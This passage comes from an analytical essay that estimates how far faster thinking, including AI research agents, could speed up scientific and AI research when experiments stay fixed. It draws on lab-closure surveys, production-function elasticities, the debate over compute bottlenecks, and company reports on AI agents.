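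A survey of life scientists compares people who work with physical samples ("wet lab") and people who work on computers ("dry lab"). In *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life scientists*, 77% of respondents had seen their institute shut down completely except for essential staff. The survey found these differences:

| | Wet lab | Dry lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lost some of their work | 73% | 31% |
| Thought they were at least 80% as productive as expected | 10% | 29% |

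The second row shows that losing access to the bench can't explain the whole drop. If the closure had affected only bench work, nearly all the dry-lab scientists should have stayed above 80%, but 71% of them fell below it. Childcare, stress and isolation could all have slowed them. The 19-point gap between the groups is a better indication of the effect of losing bench access, though it counts people, not hours, and relies on their own impressions.

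*Evaluation of psychological stress in scientific researchers during the 2019–2020 COVID-19 outbreak*, a Chinese survey, allows a similar comparison with much less data. Among science researchers, 47% reported that their programmes had halted and 32% that they had slowed. Only 12 respondents worked in the humanities and social sciences, and 6 of them reported slowing down while 5 noticed no effect.

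A complete closure can't provide an estimate of f, even with perfect records, because s is zero when an activity stops. Any project that needs bench work will then never finish, whether the bench accounts for 5% of its time or 95%. A partial slowdown would be more informative. If a laboratory ran at half speed and its projects took 30% longer, the formula would give an f of 0.3. Another 19% of the life scientists worked at institutes that were partly shut, but the survey covered lost work and productivity, not how long projects took.

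How many hours scientists lost depended on how much desk work they had saved up. The biologist spends a third of her working time at the bench. In the first week of a closure she might lose only that third, because she has data to analyse and experiments to plan. Once she finishes those, she has no new results to think about and her research stops. A survey in the first week would put her loss at 33% and one two months later might put it at 100%, although her research depends on bench work just as much as before.

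Laboratories also took time to restart. In *Survey Says*, 65% of laboratories were mostly or completely shut, and researchers expected to need about half a year on average to return to a reasonable level, since they had to thaw frozen cell lines and breed new animals. A three-month closure could therefore delay research by much more than three months, which would make bench work look like a larger share of research than it is.

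*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* compares surveys of principal investigators from April 2020 and January 2021. By January 2021, research time had largely recovered, but scientists were starting fewer new projects. The decline was similar across fields, which suggests that lost lab access was not the main cause. If it had been, the decline should have been much larger among chemists than among mathematicians.

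The closures are good evidence that wet-lab research can't carry on normally for months on thinking alone. They don't show how much sooner the research would finish if thinking were faster, because thinking was what continued.

### What a good test needs

The change in speed has to be measured directly. For example, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that it raised developers' output, counted in online code contributions, by 3.6%. If both figures apply to the same developers, AI saved them about 3.5% of their time. Writing functions would then have taken up 12% of their work before AI if the 29% written by AI took no time, or 24% if AI only halved the time those functions took. Choosing between these shares requires knowing how much time AI saves per function.

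The scope also has to stay fixed, which METR achieved fairly well by having developers define each task before the coin flip. The developers still wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference could be due to chance. A laboratory team should write down the question and the standard of evidence before it learns which tools it will have, because a faster analyst may otherwise do more analysis.

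The test should end with a finished product, such as a released program or an accepted result, because a test that stops at written code misses the review queues that He and colleagues recorded. It should also last long enough for people to reorganise their work. Demirer and colleagues found a burst of commits just after adoption that soon faded, while the effect on releases built up gradually. But the tools can also change during a long test. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, so s changed between the middle and the end of the study.

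In 2025, MIT disowned a 2024 paper about AI in a materials laboratory that had seemed to offer such a test, so the paper should not be relied on.

A laboratory could run a sound test by drawing lots to decide which projects get a new tool. Suppose new software cuts data analysis from 5 days to 1 in projects that usually take 60 days. If the projects that get the software finish in 57 days on average, f is 0.05/0.8, or about 6%. This is less than the 8% of the calendar that analysis took up, because a quarter of the 4 days saved had been float.

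A 3-day difference would be hard to measure, though. If the lengths of similar projects have a standard deviation of 15 days, a standard error of 1 day for the difference requires 450 projects in each group. Software developers can supply hundreds of two-hour tasks, but few laboratories run 900 similar projects. A more practical test for most bench research is to speed up one step, log which tasks were waiting for it and check whether the task network predicted the new finishing date.

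## Estimating whether thinking can replace experiments, with AI research as the test

Calculating a thinking-limited share means holding a project's experiments fixed, so the share can't show how many of them more thinking would let people skip. For the engineer testing pipe joints, a correct calculation cut ten rounds of testing to five. To estimate such effects for a whole field, economists use a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Here the inputs are thinking and experiments, and the output is the pace of progress.

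AI research has become the main test case, partly because both thinking and experiments can be counted. Researchers, and increasingly AI systems, do the thinking. Most experiments are trial runs of new models or training methods on computer chips, so they can be measured by the computing power they use.

### A production function with a ceiling

The usual choice is the function that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the layers of software work:

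progress = (w × T^ρ + (1 − w) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

T is the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimentation, both set to 1 at the start. The weight w measures how much thinking matters at that point, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If this elasticity is 0.7 and thinking becomes 10% more expensive relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will run about 7% more experiments per hour of thinking.

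When ρ is negative, progress has a ceiling. If E stays at 1 and T grows without limit, T^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

ceiling = (1 − w)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, w is 0.5. For ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32. For an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is 1 − 1/0.7, or about −0.43, and the ceiling is 2^2.33, or about 5.

| Elasticity | ρ | Progress with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
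|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The row with ρ = −1 is the ordinary speedup formula. Its elasticity is 0.5 instead of zero because faster thinkers leave the equipment idle for less time, even if they run the same experiments. For the biologist, whose thinking has a weight of 0.2, the ceiling on the speedup rises from 1.25 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 1.7 at 0.7 and 3.1 at 0.83 (ρ = −0.2).

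With an elasticity of 1 or more, the pace of progress has no ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of exactly 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because pay makes up about 70% of US spending on R&D. Ignoring diminishing returns, ten times the thinking then gives 10^0.7, or 5 times the progress, and a thousand times the thinking gives 126 times. With the same weight but an elasticity of 0.7, progress could never exceed 17 times its present pace, so the assumed elasticity matters more than the weight. The weight is also doubtful, because R&D pay includes pay for bench work. The paper acknowledges that thinking and human labour are different, and argues that AI might also do some of the work that currently counts as non-labour spending.

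### Research as a list of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) divides research into many tasks instead of two inputs. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which is the ρ of the production function applied to tasks.

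Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and moves money to wherever it helps most. In his main example ρ is −1 and machines account for a third of spending, roughly the non-labour share in official statistics. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress would speed up by

(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25

The ordinary speedup formula would give only 1.5. The laboratory gains another factor of 1.5 because it can move the money it used to spend on the machine tasks to the other tasks.

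| What becomes infinitely productive | Largest speedup |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks that machines do now | 1.44 |
| All the tasks that machines do now | 2.25 |
| The same, after AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks | 4 |
| The same, after AI takes over 90% of people's tasks | 225 |

AI would speed up work more by taking over slow human tasks than by getting better at the tasks machines already do. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to take over about half of people's tasks even if it were infinitely productive at them. Machines would need to become about 100 times as productive if AI took over 60% of the tasks, and about 10 times as productive if it took over 80%.

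These figures depend heavily on ρ. Jones bases his value of −1 on an earlier study with Ahmadpoor, which compared research teams in hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1. That study varied the people on a team, so it gives only weak support for applying the result to machines. His other evidence is that computers made some statistical calculations in economics millions of times faster, yet the understanding of economies did not advance nearly as fast. This is good evidence that one very fast step doesn't transform a field, but it doesn't distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 0.8.

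To apply the model to a field, a researcher would choose an outcome, such as a new drug for a particular cancer, and list the tasks that lead to it. For each task, they would compare how many correct results AI and people produce per dollar, and count the tasks where AI is cheaper. They would then run an experiment that varies the inputs to estimate ρ. Jones gives PaperBench as an example of a suitable starting point. It breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks, of which the best AI system could do 21%. He warns that the average score on such a test can mislead, because one failed step may cause a whole project to fail.

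This calculation would give progress per dollar. In the model, a month-long durability test differs from a minute-long computation only in cost, so a cheap test with a long wait has little effect on the result, even though the project's finishing date would still depend on that wait.

Elasticities can also describe different pairs of inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity below 1, but it considers only whether AI's thinking can replace human thinking. It leaves limits on computing power for experiments to future research, so its elasticity shouldn't be used to estimate how far thinking can replace experiments.

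### The dispute over computing power

If AI systems could do AI research, they might improve their own software, which would make them better researchers, and so on, without any new chips. How far this could go depends on how well their thinking could make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

In the essay that sorted medical scientists' tasks, Epoch AI argued that the process would probably stall. Of the software fields it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, although Epoch AI says it can't tell from this how far researchers' effort could replace them. It also notes that software libraries and coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating progress.

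Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used 0.7, an estimate from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. It concluded that at this elasticity the process would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. The ceiling of 5 in the table above is a limit on the speed of progress, a different quantity, so it doesn't directly confirm that conclusion.

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* replies to this essay. He gives the ceiling as 6 because he rounds ρ to −0.4. His strongest argument is that applying the manufacturing estimate to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. Factory studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could increase the thinking in a laboratory by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers,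 not of faster or cleverer ones. Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms reorganise their work to suit the new mix of inputs, and very fast thinkers might reorganise a laboratory in days.

Davidson also argues that experiments can be made to use less computing power. If researchers find a way to train a model of the same quality with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative. Davidson replies that the world can run far fewer of these than ten years ago, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed. This is evidence against the idea that large experiments strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence against a partial limit, because the number of researchers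 also grew and could have hidden the effect.

From such arguments he concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Part of his reasoning works backward from how much unlimited thinking could speed up progress. After talking to researchers about what they could do with it, he finds a ceiling below 10 times the present pace implausible, so he rejects the values of ρ that would produce one. He also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the first table, a thousandfold increase already brings progress to 10 times its present pace if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0.

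In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while human labour had grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000-fold. The reader argued that if the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson accepted this as an argument against a low elasticity when the input is raw computing power, but thought it much weaker when the input is the number of near-full-size experiments, which has changed far less. Another reader added that the ratio of inputs proves little without their prices, because computing power also became enormously cheaper.

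Davidson also raises a limit that his main arguments don't remove. If experiments have to run one after another and each takes a minimum time, progress could depend on how many rounds fit into a month, which neither more chips nor more researchers would increase. This is the serial depth from the project records, and a function of only thinking and experiments leaves it out.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

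Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They assembled 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 and assumed that each company bought the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power for the research it wanted. The function then implies

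ln(research computing per worker) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of computing)

Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. If companies respond by buying ten times as much computing per worker, the elasticity is 1. If they buy hardly any more per worker, it is close to zero.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so thinking and computing power looked like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of full-size experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research computing by the computing used to train its models. The estimate was then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace full-size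 experiments at all.

The two results differ because prices changed differently for each unit of computing. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of them per worker. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The same decade therefore suggests easy substitution if the unit is a calculation and no substitution if it is a full-size experiment.

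We can't tell from the data which unit is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it for every three on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Training computing also appears on both sides of the second equation, so it means little that the equation explains 98% of the variation.

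Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong one would not change either elasticity, because the error would only shift the constant in the equation. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both elasticities would be distorted.

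The first estimate is also less firm than its standard error suggests. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, although with equal weights this one is very high, at about 325. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49. The companies may also have bought more computing because larger models worked better, rather than because computing became cheaper. The equation would wrongly count that as substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

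### Asking AI researchers

Researchers can also estimate how much extra thinking would have helped in work they know. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times faster, which is 900 times the thinking. The copies would run on additional chips, so they wouldn't take computing power away from experiments. The interviewers asked how this would have affected a past project and how fast the whole field would advance.

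| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time in the scenario | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarizes the researchers' answers as a speedup of 2 to 20 times and reports that they were very unsure. It also cautions that the five probably represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. In the production function with equal weights and 900 times the thinking, a twofold speedup implies an elasticity of about 0.5, a tenfold one about 0.83 and a twentyfold one about 0.93. This range includes both Epoch AI's borrowed figure and Davidson's preferred range. All five researchers expected a large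 gain, but one far smaller than 900 times.

The answers also varied with the length of the period. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup over three years of progress but only about threefold over ten. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to be larger over the longer period. One interviewee expected the easy improvements to run out without more computing power, while another thought a longer period would allow a change of method as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models.

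Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra thinking would not help enormously. They thought that faster workers would save the most time on small experiments, where the time goes mainly into writing the code. Most of the time on a large experiment is run time, and researchers usually find the bugs at a smaller scale first.

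The researchers disagreed most about replacing large experiments with small ones. Researcher 1 expected a 5% gain in the experimental part of a project from running experiments at the smallest useful scale, researcher 5 expected 15% to 20%, and researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain. Results from small experiments may not carry over to larger ones. One researcher suggested that training a model on people's ratings of its answers might not improve GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, although it works on the much larger GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, a team that tested the idea only on small models would have dropped it. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ for the same reason, since one counts every calculation as useful for research and the other counts only full-size experiments.

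### The laboratories' own measures

By 2026, AI companies could report on AI agents working inside their own research teams. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

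Its main measure is the running time of agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The human total includes everyone in the organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent-hour may accomplish more or less than a researcher's hour, and some agent time goes to failed attempts.

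People also still direct much of the agents' work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so faster thinking may not be the cause. Requests for technical help may be a better indicator of time spent waiting. Researchers posted fewer of them in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions. If agents now answer questions that used to wait for a colleague, projects spend less time waiting, but OpenAI gives no figures for how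 long people waited before or after.

Anthropic measured who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on how generously they rate it.

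It would be a mistake to put 26% into the speedup formula and get a ceiling of 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, because 26% is a share of the work, not of the time that projects take. The work that people still lead also includes plenty of thinking, and some of the work that Claude leads may consist of starting training runs and waiting for them to finish.

OpenAI's 3.1 has a similar problem. Like the biologist staggering her experiments, a researcher can have ten agents work on ten ideas at once. That increases the agents' total running time and the number of experiments per person, but it doesn't make any one experiment finish sooner. Measuring the thinking-limited share would require a company to publish how long individual projects took and what each was waiting for.

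Cunningham and colleagues collect other company figures that have the same limitation. Anthropic reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff estimated their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, at about four times, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Another Anthropic figure is more relevant to whether thinking can replace experiments. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Better decisions could remove rounds of experiments, but the comparison didn't measure how many.

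### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to AI research is already large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They express this as a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms)

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They take efficiency and inputs to each triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score, and find that the third number is about 6.5. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by more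 than about 15%.

To estimate how much it really does, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain from AI for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If a fourfold gain in productivity came with those 16 points, each point added

4^(1/16) − 1 = 0.09

or about 9%. This is below the threshold, so they conclude that AI progress was probably not yet accelerating by itself, although the gain per point has been increasing.

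Each number could be well off. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. It also describes people's tasks, and people are only one input to research. If people's work has a weight of a third and the elasticity is 1, a fourfold gain raises research effort only 1.6 times, or about 3% a point. The threshold could be too high or too low. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, but don't use in the calculation, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would cut the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing ninefold a year while efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to about 31%.

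The 15% threshold measures how much more research effort a better model would have to produce for a whole company, so it isn't a thinking-limited share either. It doesn't measure how long experiments take, and a company could pass it while its largest training runs still took months.

### A direct test

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomised amounts of labour and computing power and measure their progress. This would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power and with both.

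We can use the function to calculate how large a change such a test needs. This table assumes equal weights and a fixed amount of experimentation.

| Elasticity | Source | Progress with twice the thinking | With 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, full-size experiments | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | Epoch AI, from manufacturing | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| 0.83 | Lower end of Davidson's range | 1.40 | 2.8 |
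| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw computing power | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Doubling the researchers would rule out an elasticity of zero, but the other three rows are too close to distinguish in any survey of managers. A tenfold increase in AI labour would distinguish 0.7 from 2.58 fairly easily. Even then, distinguishing Epoch AI's figure from Davidson's would require measuring research progress to within a few per cent, which nobody can do.

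A cut in experiments could also show how much researchers' output depends on them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers moved capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total experimentation hardly changed and the restriction did not provide such a test.

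## Why estimates differ between fields and methods

Two estimates of how much of biomedical research is thinking differ by 68 percentage points, mostly because they are based on different definitions of thinking. Blekhman's illustrative 5% covers only reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses, while the 73% from Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey of researchers covers every task except carrying out the experiment. The two tasks closest to Blekhman's took up about 9% of the surveyed researchers' projects, so the estimates differ by only about 4 points on the work they both cover.

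Most other pairs of figures are harder to reconcile because they differ in several ways at once.

### The main figures side by side

Cheng, Liu and colleagues surveyed 31 PhD students in computer systems, which includes the design of faster databases, networks and schedulers, for *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025). The students spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports a survey of professors at about 150 of the largest US research institutions. The 4,175 respondents spent an average of 39% of their working time on research and 9% on raising funds.

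In aerospace, McManus's manual for the Lean Aerospace Initiative (2005) puts value-adding work at 31% of charged hours. *Value Stream Analysis and Mapping*, a shorter paper from the same programme, puts it as low as 5% of total cycle time in many development efforts.

| Field and source | Activity counted | Denominator | Boundary | Method | Result | Share of elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
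| Industrial chemistry, Halbert and Ackoff | Thinking alone, or with data work and all communication | Working time | Whole job | Observers at random moments | 6% or 56% | Can't convert |
| All fields, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* | Research | Working time | Whole job | Survey of professors | 39% | Can't convert |
| Computer systems, Cheng and colleagues | Algorithm design, or with evaluation | Time spent on research | Problem to written paper | Survey of 31 students | 21.5% or 41.6% | Unclear |
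| Biomedicine, Hebenstreit and colleagues | Eight of nine tasks | Project months | Idea to publication | Survey of eight researchers | 73% | 73%, or 51% without publication and ethics approval |
| Biomedicine, Blekhman | Literature and hypotheses | Project timeline | Not stated | Illustration | 5% | 5% |
| Medical science, Epoch AI | Tasks needing only reasoning | Number of tasks | An occupation | Judging a task list | 43% | Can't convert |
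| Aerospace, Lean Aerospace Initiative | Value-adding work | Charged hours | One engineering process | Opinion survey | 31% | About 3% |
| Aerospace, *Value Stream Analysis and Mapping* | Value-adding work | Total cycle time | A development effort | Summary of earlier work | As low as 5% | As low as 5% |
| Software, Demirer and colleagues | Producing code | Releases per developer | Code to release | Effect of AI tools | About 36% | Can't convert |
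| AI research, Forethought | All thinking | Project duration | One past project | Interviews about an imagined speedup | About 34% to 93% | Same |
| Science in general, *The Novelty Bottleneck* | Serial insight | Scientific labour | A whole field | Assumption | 10% | Can't convert |

The 3% for aerospace comes from converting the manual's combined figure of 12%, probably a share of working hours, to a share of all the hours in a week.

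Five rows give a share of elapsed time, but none is strong evidence, because they rest on memory, an illustration, an imagined speedup, an opinion survey and the low end of a range.

Four of the five results marked "can't convert" came from work that didn't follow any particular project through its waiting periods, and the fifth, 10%, is an assumption. The systems figure is unclear because Cheng and colleagues describe it both as time spent in each stage and as a share of effort, so a student whose simulation ran overnight may or may not have counted those hours.

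Even an accurately measured share of elapsed time depends on how well an organisation runs. According to *Value Stream Analysis and Mapping*, early users of the method cut wasted time by 50% to 90%. If value-adding work took 5% of a job's duration, halving the remaining time would raise that share to about 10%, and cutting the remaining time by 90% would raise it to about 34%, even though the engineers would be doing the same value-adding work at the same speed.

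### Which choices move the number most

Each row of the next table keeps the evidence the same, or nearly so, and changes one choice.

| Choice | Evidence | One version | Another version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting rule | Eight biomedical projects | 9%, counting literature and hypotheses | 73%, counting all but experiment execution | 64 points |
| Who answers | Norwegian survey question on R&D time | 29%, from professors | 68%, from research fellows | 39 points |
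| Denominator | Value-adding aerospace work | 31% of charged hours | 3% of calendar time | 28 points |
| Size of the speedup | Model fitted to software data | 60%, inferred from a doubling | 37%, inferred from an unlimited speedup | 23 points |
| Start and end | Eight biomedical projects | 73%, from idea to publication | 53%, from grant application to submitted paper | 20 points |

The sorting rule has the largest effect on the estimates. The chemists' observations support this, since re-sorting them changed the result by 50 points. The order of the other factors is less certain, but the denominator probably comes second in projects with long waits that nobody has to attend. For the made-up biologist, changing the denominator lowered the share of thinking by 47 points, from 67% to 20%.

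The Norwegian gap is large partly because the question covered a whole job. When Hebenstreit and colleagues asked each person about one project, the answers ranged only from 66% to 83%, and some of that spread reflects real differences between the projects.

For the last row, I used Blekhman's estimate that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. If I add 15 months to the average project and count it as finished when the team submits its paper, 39 of the 74 months are cognitive work. This assumes that none of the 15 months is thinking, although reviewers spend part of it reading proposals.

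Counting calendar time instead of working hours can also inflate a speedup. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an AI system that completed a computer-based biomedical study in about 8 hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people, and give the speedup as 150 to 300 times. That range counts every hour of those weeks, including nights and weekends. With 40-hour weeks, the speedup is 35 to 70 times.

The table leaves out the unit (a task, a project or a field) because changing it changes what the figure describes. The unit matters most when someone quotes a speedup. One laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers claims to produce data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of 3 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that the same company also claims to have halved the time to publication, from 1.96 years to one. Both claims can be true if a typical project needed about four rounds of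 data, since each round would save nearly 3 months. Applying the 90-fold figure to a whole project would overstate the speedup by a factor of about 45.

### Cycle times across fields

The causes so far are the measurer's choices, but fields also differ in how long they have to wait for a result, how many tests they can run at once, and whether a computer can check the answer.

Suppose each round of work needs 2 days of thinking, as the biologist's does. The last column shows what share of the round this thinking would take up.

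| Work | Wait in one round | Thinking's share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Small machine-learning experiments | 15 minutes at most | over 99% |
| Sintering a new material (heating powder until it fuses) | 2 to 6 hours | 89% to 96% |
| A round of directed evolution | about a week | 22% |
| Making and testing a drug compound | about 13 days | 13% |
| A drug experiment in mice | 2 to 4 weeks | 7% to 13% |
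| A treatment's effect on people after three months | 3 months | 2% |

The first, second and last waits come from Hebenstreit and colleagues. The 15 minutes is the average time an automated system took to explore one idea, so it includes the system's own thinking. The other waits are the protein engineering, drug chemistry and mouse figures that were used earlier to count rounds of experiments.

The column probably exaggerates the differences, because few people would plan a three-month study of patients in 2 days. If they spent a month planning, thinking would take up 25% of the round. In fields where tests are quick, researchers can also think less before each one, because a mistake sets them back only minutes.

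Waits vary within a field too. In one protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, an automated system took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers who built it thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that announced it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Drug design was only one of the platform's six parts. This is the company's own claim, but it suggests that some of the waiting in mouse work comes from approvals and logistics. Other waits are harder to remove. Blekhman notes that breeding a mouse colony with the right genes takes many months, and that some disease models give no useful data until the animals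 have aged.

### Running tests in parallel

One of Hebenstreit and colleagues' respondents said that taking blood samples from 200 people took a definite time. Another pointed out that measuring an effect three months after a treatment takes three months. More clinics working in parallel could shorten the sampling, but not the three-month wait. Both appear as waiting in a project's timeline, so a share calculated from that timeline can't show which one more money could shorten.

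Access to a single facility is another limit. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (October 2026), DeBardeleben describes a hypothetical search for a material that survives an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The programme makes six of them, but only two fit into the instrument's schedule.

If the instrument could measure two samples every six months, measuring all 40 would take ten years. Agents that thought 100 times faster could propose a million compositions, but the instrument would still measure two at a time. Their thinking would help only if it improved the choice of those two. DeBardeleben therefore suggests that each request for instrument time explain how either result would change the programme.

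### Mathematics and other work that computers can check

Pure mathematicians don't have to wait for an instrument. They can write the problem, the proposed answer and the decisive check in a form that a computer can process, so each result can feed directly into the next attempt.

DeBardeleben's clearest example is the degree–diameter problem. The task is to find the largest network of points in which no point has more than a given number of links (the degree) and any point can be reached from any other in at most a given number of steps (the diameter). Finding one is hard, but a computer can check a proposed network by counting its links and steps.

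A public table tracks the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of degree and diameter. Its log lists 192 record replacements from the start of 2026 to 7 October, about one every day and a half. They affected 80 of the 126 combinations, so 112 of the replacements beat records set earlier that year.

The burst came as AI-assisted search arrived, but DeBardeleben warns that the log's history is incomplete and that the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the increase. More people may have started looking, or contributors may have become better at reporting results. Counting records also gives small and large improvements equal weight. The log is good evidence that the table changed quickly in 2026, but weaker evidence of how much faster the whole field advanced.

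Proofs are a harder case. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and in October 2026 it released 722 of the resulting manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. If each family settled one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful chat service. Agents wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but the others may contain errors.

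DeBardeleben concludes that formalisation, independent review and correction are becoming the limiting work in mathematics. Suppose a mathematician takes two weeks to check a proof that a model wrote in three hours. Making the model 100 times faster would save less than three hours. But reviewing a proof is thinking too, so nearly all the time would disappear if all thinking were instantaneous, and the thinking-limited share of the proof is close to 100%. The share is lower for the network records because some of the time goes on running search programs, which counts as a machine process.

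DeBardeleben accepts the objection that capable agents would make review less work too, but replies that some limits lie outside computation. An agent can't infer a measurement that nobody has made, and it can't take institutional responsibility for a decision. The first limit hardly affects mathematics, and the second affects it less than it affects a laboratory that handles dangerous materials.

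### Between mathematics and the laboratory

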